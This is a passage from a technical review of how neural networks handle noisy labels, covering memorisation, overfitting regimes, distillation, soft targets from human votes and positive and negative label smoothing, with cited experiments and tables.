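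Memorisation also changes how the error rate behaves at the crossover. In another experiment, a growing share of one CIFAR-10 class was relabelled as another class. The fully fitted network's error rate rose roughly in step with the share of wrong labels, instead of jumping at 50%. Memorisation, like sampling, therefore lowers accuracy below the crossover but can raise it above.

Nakkiran and Bansal put this as a conjecture. Let L be a way of sorting inputs into groups, such as cats, dogs and trucks. Suppose that a network of the same kind, trained on the same number of examples labelled by group, would put new inputs in the right group with a probability of at least 1 − ε. The conjecture is that

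(L(x), f(x)) ≈ (L(x), y)

where f(x) is the network's answer, y is the recorded label, and the two distributions differ by at most ε. In words, a fully fitted network reproduces the mix of labels in every group that it could have learned to recognise.

The result depends on the network being able to tell the groups apart. It no longer held when Nakkiran and Bansal repeated the cat experiment with a simpler, fully connected network, because that kind of network can't reliably tell cats from dogs. It also failed when they stopped training before the network had fitted the wrong labels.

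### Benign, tempered and catastrophic overfitting

Mallinar and colleagues classify learning methods by how their test error changes as the training set grows without limit while a fixed share of its labels stays wrong. Let R\* be the lowest possible error and K the number of classes, so random guessing gives an error of 1 − 1/K.

| Type of overfitting | Test error with unlimited data | Examples |
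| --- | --- | --- |
| Benign | R\* | Networks stopped early; nearest neighbours, if the number consulted grows with the data |
| Tempered | Between R\* and 1 − 1/K | Networks that fit every label; a single nearest neighbour |
| Catastrophic | 1 − 1/K | Some models with just enough weights to fit the training data |

(When the task is to predict a number, catastrophic overfitting means that the error grows without limit. Networks stopped early count as benign here although they don't fit every label.)

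Their tests on photographs of house numbers show the difference between the first two types. They trained networks to tell 0s from 1s with different shares of flipped labels. When they stopped training at the best moment, the test error approached zero as the training set grew, even with considerable noise. When they trained until the networks had fitted every label, the error settled at a level that more data didn't reduce. Each extra percentage point of flipped labels then added about one point of error, as we would expect from a sampler.

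Many theoretical papers had concluded that fitting wrong labels can be benign. Mallinar and colleagues explain that most of these results assume more input dimensions than training examples. MNIST does not meet this assumption because it has far more training images than pixels per image.

For kernel regression, which predicts a number from an input's similarity to the training examples, the extra error from fitting noisy labels can be calculated. The similarity measure, called the kernel, has a list of eigenvalues that describe how readily the method fits each pattern, from the smoothest to the most jagged. If the i-th eigenvalue is proportional to i^(−α), with α above 1, and the noise has variance σ², the mean squared error on new noisy data approaches ασ² as the training set grows. Of this, σ² is unavoidable and (α − 1)σ² comes from fitting the noise. For the common Laplace kernel, α is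 1 + 1/d for inputs with d dimensions, so with ten dimensions the extra error is 10% of the noise variance. Eigenvalues that shrink much faster, as with the Gaussian kernel, lead to catastrophic overfitting. With either kernel, adding a fixed penalty that keeps the method from fitting every label exactly makes the result benign.

Madhow and Wang (2026) ask in *Deep lifts* whether tempered overfitting depends on how a network is trained. They consider a network chosen at random from all those of a given size that fit every training label, right or wrong. If a much smaller network could represent the correct rule, the larger network can implement it in so many ways that a random choice usually generalises. When a share ε of the labels is wrong and the network's depth grows with the amount of data, they prove that the error is at most about Wε, where W is the network's width, ignoring logarithmic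 factors. This limit is proportional to the noise, which is consistent with tempered overfitting. But for a network 512 units wide, the limit is above 100% once more than about 0.2% of labels are wrong, so it can't explain the accuracies measured in experiments at 20% noise.

### A sampler can be a good teacher

A network that reproduces a 20% error rate is a poor classifier, but its answers can still be used to train a good one. Kaplun, Malach and colleagues (2022) explain why in *Knowledge Distillation*. As with nearest neighbours, a majority vote removes most errors if they are independent. If 11 networks each have an independent 20% chance of misreading the same image of a 1, the majority is wrong about 1.2% of the time.

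Kaplun and colleagues mislabelled 20% of the images in each CIFAR-10 class as one particular other class, for example cats as dogs. A single network that fully fitted these labels made the same errors on test images, but the errors almost disappeared when they combined ten such networks. Their theorem for two classes requires many more networks, 16·log(3/ε)/γ² for an error of ε, where γ is the smallest gap between the probabilities of the correct and the wrong label. With 20% of labels flipped, γ is 0.6, so an error of 1% would take about 250 networks, each trained on its own sample of data.

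Running ten networks on every new image takes a lot of computation, so Kaplun and colleagues used the networks as teachers for a single student. They trained the student on a large set of new images, each labelled by one of the ten teachers chosen at random. The student's test errors showed no trace of the original noise.

The student can learn the correct class despite the teachers' errors because the errors are scattered, so the correct class is still the most common label among similar new images. The student also trains on many more images than the teachers did, which makes the errors harder to memorise. Like a majority vote among annotators, the method can't help where a wrong label is more common than the correct one.

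Kaplun and colleagues also show that it can take far less data to become a sampler than to become a good classifier. Suppose all training examples are copies of one image, each labelled correctly with a probability of 51% and wrongly with a probability of 49%. A learner that copies the label of a single example already has the right mix of answers on average, but it needs thousands of examples to find out which label is more common. This may be one reason large networks trained on limited data behave like samplers.

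### Why memorising rare examples can be worthwhile

Vitaly Feldman pointed out in 2020 that memorisation also has a benefit. *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?* (2023) summarises his argument that a large share of the examples in typical datasets have features that occur only once in the training set, and that a network has to memorise these examples to predict similar ones correctly.

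Suppose a few people write 7s that look more like 2s, and the training set contains one image by each of them, correctly labelled 7. If a network ignored every label that contradicts the general pattern, it would also ignore these correct labels and misread the same people's 7s in future.

The network can't distinguish an unusual 7 that looks like a 2 from an ordinary 2 mislabelled as a 7, so whether memorisation helps depends on how common each is. Suppose that 10,000 training images look like 2s, but 100 of them are unusual 7s. If annotators label 0.2% of the true 2s as 7s, there are about 20 wrong labels, and about five in six of the 7 labels are correct. Memorising them should improve accuracy. If annotators mislabel 5% of the true 2s, there are about 495 wrong labels, and only about one in six of the 7 labels is correct. Stopping before memorisation is then better on average, but the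 network will misclassify the unusual 7s.

### Labels redrawn at every step

Redrawing labels makes memorisation harder because the label a network fits at one step may change at the next. *DisturbLabel* showed that redrawing them can improve accuracy when the original labels are correct. Huang and colleagues' theory explains how the network can keep learning the class while it stops memorising.

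Huang and colleagues use a model in which the class signal is the same for every example of a class, while the irrelevant variation is a random pattern that differs for each example. The network can reduce its training loss by learning either. It learns the signal from all the examples, so if a few labels flip at each step, the update is a little smaller but still points in the right direction. It learns each random pattern from only one example, so whenever that example's label flips, the update undoes part of what the network has memorised. They prove that memorisation then stays below a constant level while signal learning keeps growing.

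They restrict this result to weak signals and inputs with many more dimensions than there are examples. With a strong signal, ordinary training already generalises well in such models. They also trained an image network on part of CIFAR-10 after adding noise to the fine detail of the images. Redrawing labels improved accuracy, and the improvement grew as the noise increased.

The theory starts from correct labels, but a real dataset may already contain errors that stay the same throughout training. Suppose a fifth of the 1s are recorded as 7s. A network that memorises the recorded labels can reach a loss of 0, while the lowest loss for a network that treats all 1s alike is 0.50. Now suppose the training program also swaps each image's recorded label between "1" and "7" with a probability of 20%, drawn afresh at every step. Memorising the recorded labels doesn't help a network predict the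 swaps, so the lowest loss with memorising rises to 0.50. For a network that treats all 1s alike, the label is "1" 68% of the time, so the lowest loss rises to 0.63. The swaps therefore reduce the gain from memorising the errors from 0.50 to about 0.13, but a network that trains for long enough can still memorise them.

### Human and web errors

Most of these experiments use artificial label errors that are unrelated to the image's content. A network may learn real errors differently if it can partly predict them from the image.

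Errors by human annotators seem to behave much like artificial ones on CIFAR-10. In *Fisher Rank Inflation*, Bathula and Joshi (2026) studied these errors by calculating each training example's gradient in the network's last layer. They then measured how many different directions the gradients cover, which they call the effective rank. The effective rank rises while a network memorises wrong labels, because these labels pull the weights in directions that correct labels rarely use, and falls once the network has fitted them. With artificial errors on 60% of the labels, it peaked at about 97, compared with 29 for clean labels.

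The same rise and fall occurred with the human errors in CIFAR-10N. Bathula and Joshi found that 94% of the 100 examples that contributed most to the effective rank at the peak were mislabelled. With artificial errors, the share was between 69% and 96%, depending on the dataset and network. This fits the estimate by Zhu and colleagues, which suggests that most of the human errors are scattered.

Wrongly labelled images from the web can reduce a network's accuracy less than artificial label errors do. In *Understanding Deep Learning on Controlled Noisy Labels*, Jiang and Yang (2020) describe how Google researchers searched the web for class names such as "ladybug" and had three to five people check each result. They then replaced up to 80% of the correct images in two datasets with wrongly labelled images from the search. On Stanford Cars, a collection of car photographs labelled by model,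 a network reached an accuracy of 66% with 60% web errors but only 9% with 60% artificial errors.

Jiang and Yang list several differences that may explain this gap. Mislabelled images from the web tend to resemble correctly labelled ones, and many of them belong to none of the dataset's classes. A fly labelled "ladybug" does less damage than a ladybug labelled "truck", just as images from outside the dataset did less damage in Rolnick and colleagues' experiments. Web errors also depend on the individual image. For example, people confuse two Honda models more often in photographs taken from the side than from the front.

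They also report that networks trained on web errors may not learn the general pattern first, at least for classes as similar as car models, so stopping early may not help. A likely reason is that errors which depend on visible features are themselves a pattern. In the digit example, if every 1 with a long upstroke is labelled 7, a network can bring its training loss close to zero with one general rule about upstrokes, without memorising any individual image. It may learn that rule as early as it learns the correct ones.

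## Calibrated and biased soft targets

The loss on a soft target has a minimum, so once a network matches the target, memorising details of individual images cannot lower the loss further. Matching the target exactly is correct if its probabilities describe real ambiguity, but if they come from an error that annotators make repeatedly, the network reproduces that error.

### One target for two different inputs

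Suppose two scanned digits each have a target of 0.6 for "7" and 0.4 for "1". The first is ambiguous, because 60% of the people who draw this shape mean a 7 and 40% mean a 1. The second is a clear 1 with a long upstroke, which 60% of annotators misread as a 7. The table shows what happens if a network matches the target on both.

| | Ambiguous digit | Clear 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How often "7" is the correct class | 60% | 0% |
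| Accuracy of top-1 prediction | 60% | 0% |
| Highest possible accuracy | 60% | 100% |
| Average loss, measured on the correct class | 0.67 | 0.92 |
| Lowest possible average loss | 0.67 | 0 |

No output does better than 0.6 and 0.4 on the ambiguous digit. Any shift towards "1" would improve the output on the clear 1, but training pushes the network back to 0.6 and 0.4.

Which class is correct can also depend on what the classifier is for. In *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*, Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026) point out that a digit its writer meant as a 7 may look like a 1 to most other people. A program that reads postcodes should recover what the writer meant, whereas one that predicts how people will read a digit should match their votes. For the second purpose, the target is calibrated for both digits in the table.

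### Why a calibrated target teaches more per example

Calibrated soft targets give the same average loss as sampled labels, without the variance from drawing the labels. *A Statistical Perspective on Distillation* (Menon, Rawat and colleagues, 2021) proves this for any fixed network.

Suppose we want to know which of two networks is better on the ambiguous digit.

| | Network A | Network B |
| --- | --- | --- |
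| Probability given to "7" | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Loss if the label is 7 | 0.22 | 0.51 |
| Loss if the label is 1 | 1.61 | 0.92 |
| Loss for the soft target | 0.78 | 0.67 |

One image with a soft target is enough to show that network B is better. With a single hard label, network A has the lower loss whenever the label is 7, which happens in 60% of cases. With ten such images, each with one hard label, A still has the lower average loss 17% of the time, because that happens whenever at least eight of the ten labels are 7. Network A's loss on one hard label has a standard deviation of 0.68, so reducing the standard deviation of the average to 0.05 takes about 180 labels.

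The advantage disappears if the image certainly belongs to one class, because every draw then gives the same label. It also disappears if the network has the same loss for every label the image might get.

Menon and colleagues tested the idea on two overlapping clouds of points in ten dimensions, for which they could calculate the true class probabilities. The clouds overlap so much that even the best possible classifier is right only about 79% of the time. They trained a linear classifier on 5 to 500 points and repeated each test 100 times. With few points, training on the true probabilities gave noticeably higher accuracy than training on hard labels, and the gap narrowed as the number of points grew.

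*Knowledge Distillation Based on Transformed Teacher Matching* argues that lower variance doesn't by itself explain why accuracy improves. The proof is about the loss, and a better estimate of the loss need not change which class the network scores highest.

### What errors in the probabilities cost

Outside such synthetic tests, the true probabilities are unknown, and the targets are only estimates of them. For this case, Menon and colleagues derive a bound of the form

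E[(R̃ − R)²] ≤ V/N + c·(E‖t(x) − p\*(x)‖)²

Here R is the true average loss, and R̃ is the loss measured on N examples with soft targets t(x). V is the variance of that loss from one image to the next, p\*(x) is the true class probabilities, and c is a constant. The first term shrinks as N grows, but the second depends only on the distance between t(x) and p\*(x). That distance is zero for the ambiguous digit and √(0.6² + 0.6²) ≈ 0.85 for the clear 1.

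*Learning with Confidence* (de Vries and Thierens, 2024) reports a simulation that compared hard labels with soft targets for estimating the centres of two overlapping clouds of points. With hard labels, each centre was estimated by averaging the points labelled as that class. With soft targets, it was estimated by averaging all the points, each weighted by its probability of belonging to that class. The simulation used sample sizes from 4 to 10,000 points, with 100,000 repetitions for each size. When the probabilities were exact, soft targets gave better estimates at every size, especially when points were few or one class was rare.

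De Vries and Thierens then added random errors with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the probabilities and left the hard labels clean. The soft targets still gave better estimates with up to about 50 data points, but the hard labels were better with more. Random errors that average to zero should cancel in a large sample, so the lasting harm probably comes from having to keep the probabilities between 0 and 1. Near zero, they had to cut off the errors that would have made a probability negative, but the positive errors remained, so points that clearly belonged to one class kept a little weight in the other. This would also explain why, in large samples, the noisy targets did worst when one class was rare, because the small amounts of misplaced weight from the common class can add up to more than the rare class's own weight.

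A teacher network's accuracy is a poor guide to the quality of its soft targets. Menon and colleagues took the true probabilities of their synthetic problem and moved them closer to or further from 0.5 without changing which class was more likely. A probability of 0.8 could become 0.51 or 0.97. All these teachers had the same accuracy, but students learned best from the undistorted probabilities. On CIFAR-100, they compared teachers with 8 to 56 layers. Accuracy kept rising with depth, but beyond 14 layers the teachers' probabilities became less well calibrated, and the 14-layer teacher produced the best student. Morad and colleagues recommend Bayesian networks as teachers because their probabilities tend to be better calibrated.

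### Why small networks gain from soft targets

Soft targets can also help when the classes are hardly ambiguous. Mandal, Lin and Srikant (2024), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Soft-Label vs Hard-Label Training in Neural Networks*, trained very small networks to tell the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9. The soft targets came from a teacher with 512 hidden units. They ran the experiment on all ten digits and again without 1, 4, 7 and 9, which are easy to confuse.

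| Digits | Hidden units in the student | Hard labels | Soft targets | Teacher |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Without 1, 4, 7 and 9 | 8 | 97.2% | 97.7% | 98.8% |
| Without 1, 4, 7 and 9 | 4 | 93.0% | 95.8% | 98.8% |
| All ten | 8 | 95.8% | 96.6% | 98.3% |
| All ten | 4 | 88.8% | 95.6% | 98.3% |

The soft targets helped most with the smallest network on the harder task. Nearly every MNIST digit has one correct class, so averaging over random labels can't explain much of this gain.

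Mandal and colleagues offer an explanation for networks with one hidden layer. Let γ be the margin by which a very wide network could separate the two classes, and ε the error we are willing to accept. They prove that a number of hidden units proportional to 1/(γ²ε) is enough with soft targets, while their result for hard labels requires a number proportional to 1/γ⁴, ignoring logarithms. If the classes are hard to separate, γ is small and the second number is much larger. In the proofs, the difference comes from how far the weights have to move. With a soft target, the loss is lowest at a finite score, which the network can reach close to its starting weights. With a hard label, the loss keeps falling as the score grows, so the weights have to move a distance that grows with 1/γ. Both results only show how many units are sufficient, so a smaller network might do as well with either kind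 of target.

### Training on human votes

Peterson and colleagues ran the best-known test of soft targets based on human votes. They trained eight kinds of convolutional network on 9,000 CIFAR-10 images at a time, using either the roughly 51 votes per image or the usual hard labels. They then tested the networks on the 50,000 CIFAR-10 images without votes and on other image collections, each less similar to the training images than the last. In the least similar collection, photographs of ibexes and gazelles counted as "deer".

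Training on the votes raised accuracy from 83.5% to 84.5% on CIFAR-10 and from 49.4% to 51.4% on the most distant collection. The loss fell much more, from 0.7 to 0.5 and from 2.9 to 1.8. Networks trained on votes were far less confident when wrong and only slightly less confident when right.

Peterson and colleagues tested whether any spread of probability would be enough by taking networks already trained on CIFAR-10 and training them further on different targets. For one network, the loss measured against people's votes on new images was 0.51 after further training on hard labels, 0.36 when each image's target was the average votes for its class, and 0.28 when the target was the image's own votes. Hard labels drawn at random from each image's votes also gave 0.28, as expected, since training on them gives the same average loss as training on the votes themselves. The benefit therefore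 came from the information in the votes, which the network could also learn from hard labels.

People disagree less when classifying images than in many language tasks. Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2025) compared votes with majority labels as training targets on three datasets in *Soft-Label Training Preserves Epistemic Uncertainty*, an earlier version of *Distributions In, Distributions Out*. In the first dataset, 100 people per example judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The second has about seven politeness ratings per text. The third consists of 1,103 CIFAR-10 images, selected to cover the whole range from agreement to disagreement. The researchers trained a small classifier on features from a large network whose weights they left unchanged. The divergence in the table is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the votes and the classifier's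 probabilities.

| Dataset | Accuracy, majority labels | Accuracy, votes | Divergence, majority labels | Divergence, votes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sentence pairs | 51.8% | 55.3% | 0.37 | 0.32 |
| Politeness | 52.0% | 52.0% | 0.43 | 0.36 |
| CIFAR-10 selection | 78.5% | 78.1% | 0.60 | 0.41 |

Accuracy improved only on the sentence pairs, but the divergence fell on all three datasets. Singh and colleagues report an average reduction of 32%. However, their figures for the three datasets are 13%, 16% and 32%, which average about 20%. The classifier's uncertainty also correlated more strongly with people's disagreements, although the correlation was still only between 0.28 and 0.49.

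These results show that the classifier learned to predict the annotators' votes, but not whether those votes were right. For the clear 1 that most annotators misread, an output of 0.6 for "7" and 0.4 for "1" gets the best possible score, a divergence of zero, because it matches the votes exactly.

### Conveying doubt or restraining confidence

Collecting several votes per image spreads the target over several classes and can also correct the leading class if the original label was wrong. Pavlovic and colleagues separated the two effects by training on the original labels, on new majority labels and on the full votes. They recruited 480 people, who answered "yes", "no" or "unsure" for each of the ten digits, and collected about six such judgements per image.

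They used part of MNIST and a set of artificial digits. Another team had made each artificial digit by blending two digits and labelling the result with a network. The label most people chose differed from the original label on about 3% of the MNIST images and 33% of the artificial ones. The table gives results for LeNet, a small convolutional network, with accuracy measured against the majority labels.

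| Images | Accuracy, original labels | Accuracy, majority labels | Accuracy, votes | Divergence, majority labels | Divergence, votes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST, annotators agreed | 93.9% | 93.5% | 95.2% | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| MNIST, annotators disagreed | 73.9% | 73.7% | 76.6% | 1.66 | 0.67 |
| Artificial, annotators agreed | 77.7% | 92.5% | 96.5% | 0.27 | 0.26 |
| Artificial, annotators disagreed | 56.3% | 60.7% | 65.1% | 0.91 | 0.48 |

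On MNIST, correcting the labels made no difference, and the small gain in accuracy came from the spread of the votes. On the artificial digits where people agreed, most of the gain came from correcting the leading class. The votes' largest effect was to cut the divergence for disputed images by about half or more.

Pavlovic and colleagues conclude that human soft targets are mainly useful as a regulariser that restrains the network's confidence and makes training more stable. Label smoothing also restrains confidence, but by the same amount on every image. On the artificial digits, human votes lowered LeNet's average confidence more where people disagreed (from 0.73 to 0.61) than where they agreed (from 0.92 to 0.89). On MNIST, the correlation between the network's confidence and the share of unsure annotators was −0.70 when it was trained on votes and −0.47 when it was trained on majority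 labels.

The votes therefore limit confidence by showing which images are doubtful. Pavlovic and colleagues didn't compare the votes with label smoothing, but two other results support this reading. Peterson and colleagues found that each image's own votes worked better than the average votes of its class. In Gheibi and Ghazizadeh's CIFAR-10 comparison, the calibration error was three times as high with label smoothing as with votes.

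The artificial digits also show how a wrong target can go unnoticed. One LeNet was trained on labels from the other team's network, and another on human votes. Scored against the network's labels, the first was right on 88% of the disputed images and the second on only 59%. Scored against people's majority choice, the first was right on 56% and the second on 65%. If the test labels contain the same systematic errors as the training labels, the classifier that reproduces those errors looks like the better one.

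The "unsure" answers may help to tell ambiguity from error. On some images, people's answers conflicted although nobody marked "unsure", and Pavlovic and colleagues attribute this to annotator noise. On others, more than half of the annotators were unsure. But people who confidently misread an image in the same way won't mark "unsure", so the absence of "unsure" answers doesn't prove that the leading class is correct.

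### What the lower-ranked classes add

A hard label discards both the probability of the leading class and the way the remaining probability divides among the others. Sugiyama and Uchida (2025), in *Learning from Hard Labels with Additional Supervision on Non-Hard-Labeled Classes*, separate these two losses. Suppose the recorded label is y, the true probabilities are p\* and the soft target is s. Then

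KL(p\*, s) = (1 − p\*ᵧ)·KL(split of p\* among the other classes, split of s among them) + KL((p\*ᵧ, 1 − p\*ᵧ), (sᵧ, 1 − sᵧ))

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The first part measures whether the target divides the remaining probability correctly, and the second whether it gives the recorded class the right probability.

For example, suppose a digit is a 7 with probability 0.6, a 1 with probability 0.3 and a 9 with probability 0.1, and its recorded label is 7. Label smoothing with ε = 0.1 gives a target of 0.91 for "7" and 0.01 for each other digit. This target's divergence from the true distribution is 1.00, of which 0.35 comes from giving "7" too much probability and 0.65 from spreading the remainder evenly over the other digits. Lowering the probability of "7" to 0.6 removes only the 0.35. To remove the 0.65, the target has to make "1" three times as probable as "9" and give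 the other digits zero probability.

Sugiyama and Uchida conclude that information about the alternatives is more useful than an annotator's confidence in the chosen label. In their experiments, naming the one or two most likely other classes and giving them a fixed share of the target was enough.

### Targets whose leading class is wrong

The lower-ranked classes can matter even more when a soft target gives the highest probability to a wrong class. In *Learning From Biased Soft Labels* (2023), Yuan, Shi and colleagues ask when a network can still learn the correct class from such targets. They reduce each soft target to a list of its k most probable classes and define two quantities.

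- Unreliability (η) is the probability that the correct class is missing from the list.
- Ambiguity (γ) is the highest probability with which any particular wrong class appears in the list.

The correct class is in a share 1 − η of the lists. A wrong class appears in at most a share γ of those lists and, in the worst case, in every list that lacks the correct class. The correct class is therefore the most frequent one if

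1 − η > γ·(1 − η) + η, or equivalently γ < 1 − η/(1 − η)

For instance, if the correct class is missing from 20% of the lists, any wrong class may appear in up to 75% of the lists that include the correct class. The same crossover applies to lists as to single labels. Yuan and colleagues prove that under this condition the student that best fits the lists is also the best classifier.

They also state a theorem for finite datasets that requires only η + γ < 1. But for small error rates, its formula for the number of examples is defined only when the correct class is missing from at least half of the lists, so it gives no usable number for good targets.

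Suppose the four most probable digits in the target for each image of a 1 are "1" and three wrong digits chosen at random, and "1" never comes first. A network trained only on the leading digit would never learn to answer "1". The full lists help because "1" is in all of them, while each wrong digit is in only a third. Among five similar images, the chance that some wrong digit appears in all five lists is less than 4%.

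Yuan and colleagues built teachers that behave roughly this way. Their training loss penalised a teacher for ranking the correct class first or dropping it from the top few, and pushed it to include random wrong classes. The table compares the least and most accurate of these teachers with ordinary ones.

| Dataset | Teacher | Teacher's accuracy | Student's accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 95.3% | 95.7% |
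| CIFAR-10 | Least accurate biased teacher | 19.1% | 88.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | Most accurate biased teacher | 28.1% | 90.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | Ordinary | 78.1% | 79.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | Least accurate biased teacher | 21.9% | 68.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | Most accurate biased teacher | 28.1% | 72.1% |

The gap between teacher and student is large, but Yuan and colleagues trained the teachers with the correct labels and designed the loss to keep the correct class near the top of the teachers' predictions. A weak model that labels data without access to the correct labels lacks this advantage. Yuan and colleagues also updated the students' targets after every epoch with the students' own predictions, which lets a student settle on the class that fits best across many images.

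Most of the CIFAR-10 targets gave the highest probability to a wrong class, but averaged over all images of a class, they gave about 0.2 to the correct class and about 0.09 to each of the others. A student that learns the average target for similar images will therefore rank the correct class first.

In another test, Yuan and colleagues trained students on unranked lists of candidate classes. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 94.0% with both unreliability and ambiguity at 10%. Raising unreliability alone to 50% lowered accuracy only to 91.9%, while raising ambiguity alone to 50% lowered it to 85.1%. With both at 50%, the correct class should be no more common in the lists than any other, yet the student scored 78.0%. The lists probably contained the correct class more often than the stated rate implies.

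### When the lower-ranked classes don't help

The lists can't be used to tell two classes apart if they always appear together. This problem can be missed with the printed definition of ambiguity, which averages over all images outside a class. If "7" is wrongly listed for every 1 but for no other digit, it appears in only about a ninth of the lists for digits that aren't 7s. The proof requires the limit on γ to hold for each kind of image, and for the 1s γ is 100%.

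The clear 1 from the beginning of this section is such a case. If every similar 1 has a target of 0.6 for "7" and 0.4 for "1", a student trained on these targets will predict "7" for such images.

The target of 0.4 for "1" keeps some information about the correct class. If real 7s have a target of 1 for "7", their target for "1" is 0, so the lower threshold that Natarajan and colleagues derived for answering "1", here 0.2, still separates the two kinds of image. Majority labels would lose this information because both kinds would be labelled 7.

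This correction fails if the dataset also contains ambiguous digits with the same target. The lower threshold classifies those as 1s too, which is wrong 60% of the time, while the usual threshold misclassifies every clear 1. No rule that uses only the student's probabilities can give the best answer for both kinds of digit, because their probabilities are identical.

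## Training methods that reduce the influence of wrong labels

Good soft targets require many votes per image, but most datasets have one label per image and no indication of which labels are wrong. Methods for such data change the targets, the loss function or the choice of training examples. Most of them rely on the correct label being the most common one among similar images, or on the network learning the right answer before it memorises the wrong one, and they need neither a transition matrix nor trusted labels.

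### Why smoothing noisy labels can help

Label smoothing is the simplest of these methods. On average, it has the same effect as replacing some labels with random ones, so in theory it should make the problem worse. Suppose uniform noise has replaced 20% of the labels in a set of digits, so that a 1 has the label "1" with probability 0.82. Smoothing with ε = 0.1 lowers the average target for "1" further, to 0.75.

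Lukasik and colleagues nevertheless found that smoothing helps. They replaced 20% of the training labels at random and trained a 32-layer residual network with a smoothing weight of 0.1. For comparison, they tried forward and backward correction, using 0.1 in place of the noise rate.

| Dataset | No change | Label smoothing | Forward correction | Backward correction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
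| CIFAR-10 | 80.4% | 84.0% | 80.8% | 77.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | 57.1% | 60.7% | 61.3% | 53.9% |

Larger weights improved all three methods, and loss correction was generally the most accurate at the largest weights. On ImageNet, smoothing gained less than a point.

The comparison with backward correction is odd because the two methods do opposite things. Let ℓ(k) be the loss for class k and y the recorded label. For uniform noise, the two losses are proportional to

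smoothing: ℓ(y) + [ε/((1 − ε)K)]·Σₖ ℓ(k)

backward correction: ℓ(y) − (ε/K)·Σₖ ℓ(k)

Backward correction subtracts the sum of the losses over all classes, whereas label smoothing adds it. With unlimited data and the right weight on this sum, backward correction, unlike smoothing, gives the same average loss as clean labels.

Lukasik and colleagues attribute the benefit of smoothing to regularisation. The sum that smoothing adds to the loss is lowest when the network gives every class the same probability. In a linear classifier, that happens when all the weights are zero, so smoothing acts much like a penalty on large weights. In their example with two clouds of points, flipping 5% of the labels in one cloud moved the classifier's boundary towards that cloud, and either smoothing or a weight penalty moved it back.

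Smoothing also reduced memorisation of wrong labels. On CIFAR-100, the network trained without smoothing predicted the correct class for 40% of the mislabelled training images and the recorded wrong class for 18%. With a smoothing weight of 0.2, the shares were 53% and 8%. But memorising a wrong label still lowers the training loss. If an image of a 1 has the fixed label 7, its smoothed target at ε = 0.1 is 0.91 for "7", so a network that fits this target exactly gives the wrong answer.

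Much stronger smoothing can work even better. Lu, Xu and He (2023) found in *Rethinking Label Refurbishment* that the best smoothing weights for uniform noise on MNIST and CIFAR-10 were 0.8 or 0.9. At 0.9, the recorded class has a target of 0.19 and every other class 0.09. These targets contain so little information that the network learns slowly and the network's weights stay close to their starting values, which limits how well it can memorise individual images.

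Smoothing never changes which class has the highest average target, so it helps only if the correct label is already the most common one. If annotators label every 1 with a long upstroke as a 7, the smoothed targets for those images all favour "7", and the network learns to classify them as 7s.

### Subtracting the noise instead

Wei, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *To Smooth or Not?*, found that the advantage of smoothing disappears when many labels are wrong, and that a negative smoothing weight can then do better. With three classes and a weight of −0.3, the target becomes 1.2 for the recorded class and −0.1 for each of the others, which still add up to one but are not probabilities, since those must lie between zero and one.

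A short calculation shows why this can undo uniform noise. If noise replaces a share ε of the labels with random draws, the average label for an image with true class probabilities p\* is (1 − ε)·p\* + ε/K. Smoothing with weight r turns this into

(1 − r)(1 − ε)·p\* + [1 − (1 − r)(1 − ε)]/K

The average target equals p\* if (1 − r)(1 − ε) = 1, which gives r = −ε/(1 − ε).

In the digit example, ε = 0.2, so r = −0.25. The target is 1.225 for the labelled digit and −0.025 for each other digit. An image of a 1 has the label "1" with probability 0.82, so its average target for "1" is 0.82 × 1.225 − 0.18 × 0.025 = 1. Each wrong digit is the label with probability 0.02, so its average target is 0.02 × 1.225 − 0.98 × 0.025 = 0. With two classes and 30% of labels flipped, the method gives weights of 1.75 and −0.75, the same as backward correction. Wei and colleagues prove that the two methods are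 equivalent whenever the noise is uniform.

The formula also shows when positive smoothing should be better. Let r\* be the smoothing weight that would give the best classifier on clean labels. Noise has a smoothing effect of its own, so the best weight on noisy labels is positive if ε is below r\* and negative if it is above. For example, if r\* is 0.1, the best weight is about 0.05 when 5% of the labels are random and about −0.13 when 20% are.

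Wei and colleagues tested weights from 0.8 to −6 on image data with uniform noise. The table shows the positive weight and the negative weight that gave the highest accuracy in each case.

| Dataset | Labels that are wrong | Best positive weight | No smoothing | Best negative weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | 20% | 88.9% | 85.1% | 88.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 40% | 82.1% | 80.4% | 84.5% |
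| CIFAR-10 | 60% | 74.2% | 75.3% | 77.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 40% | 54.3% | 48.0% | 58.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 60% | 41.6% | 38.1% | 46.5% |

Negative smoothing weights became more accurate than positive ones as the noise increased, which the theory predicts. But the best weights don't match the formula. With 20% of the CIFAR-10 labels wrong, the formula gives about −0.29 if clean labels need no smoothing, while the most accurate weights were 0.8 and −6, at opposite ends of the range. The formula assumes unlimited data, so it doesn't account for memorisation, which strong positive smoothing limits.

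Negative smoothing can even encourage memorisation. *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification* (2024) points out that a network's probabilities can never reach a target outside the range from 0 to 1, so the loss has no minimum and training can become unstable. If the target for "7" is 1.225, then even when the network gives "7" a probability of 1, the label still pushes its score up with a strength of 0.225. In one of Wei and colleagues' tests, with 10% of labels flipped and a weight of −1.5, the average loss fell to about −62,000.

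Wei and colleagues avoided this problem by starting with ordinary training, so that the network learned the general pattern first, and then switching to the negative weight. For the CIFAR tests, they report the better of two results, one from this schedule and one from using the same weight throughout.

Positive and negative smoothing both rely on the correct label being the most common, but negative smoothing also relies on the errors being spread evenly. When Wei and colleagues mislabelled 20% of CIFAR-10 in an uneven pattern, the best positive weight gave 90.5% accuracy and the best negative weight gave 89.7%. If every 1 written with a long upstroke is labelled 7, a negative weight makes the network more confident that those 1s are 7s.

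### Smoothed teachers

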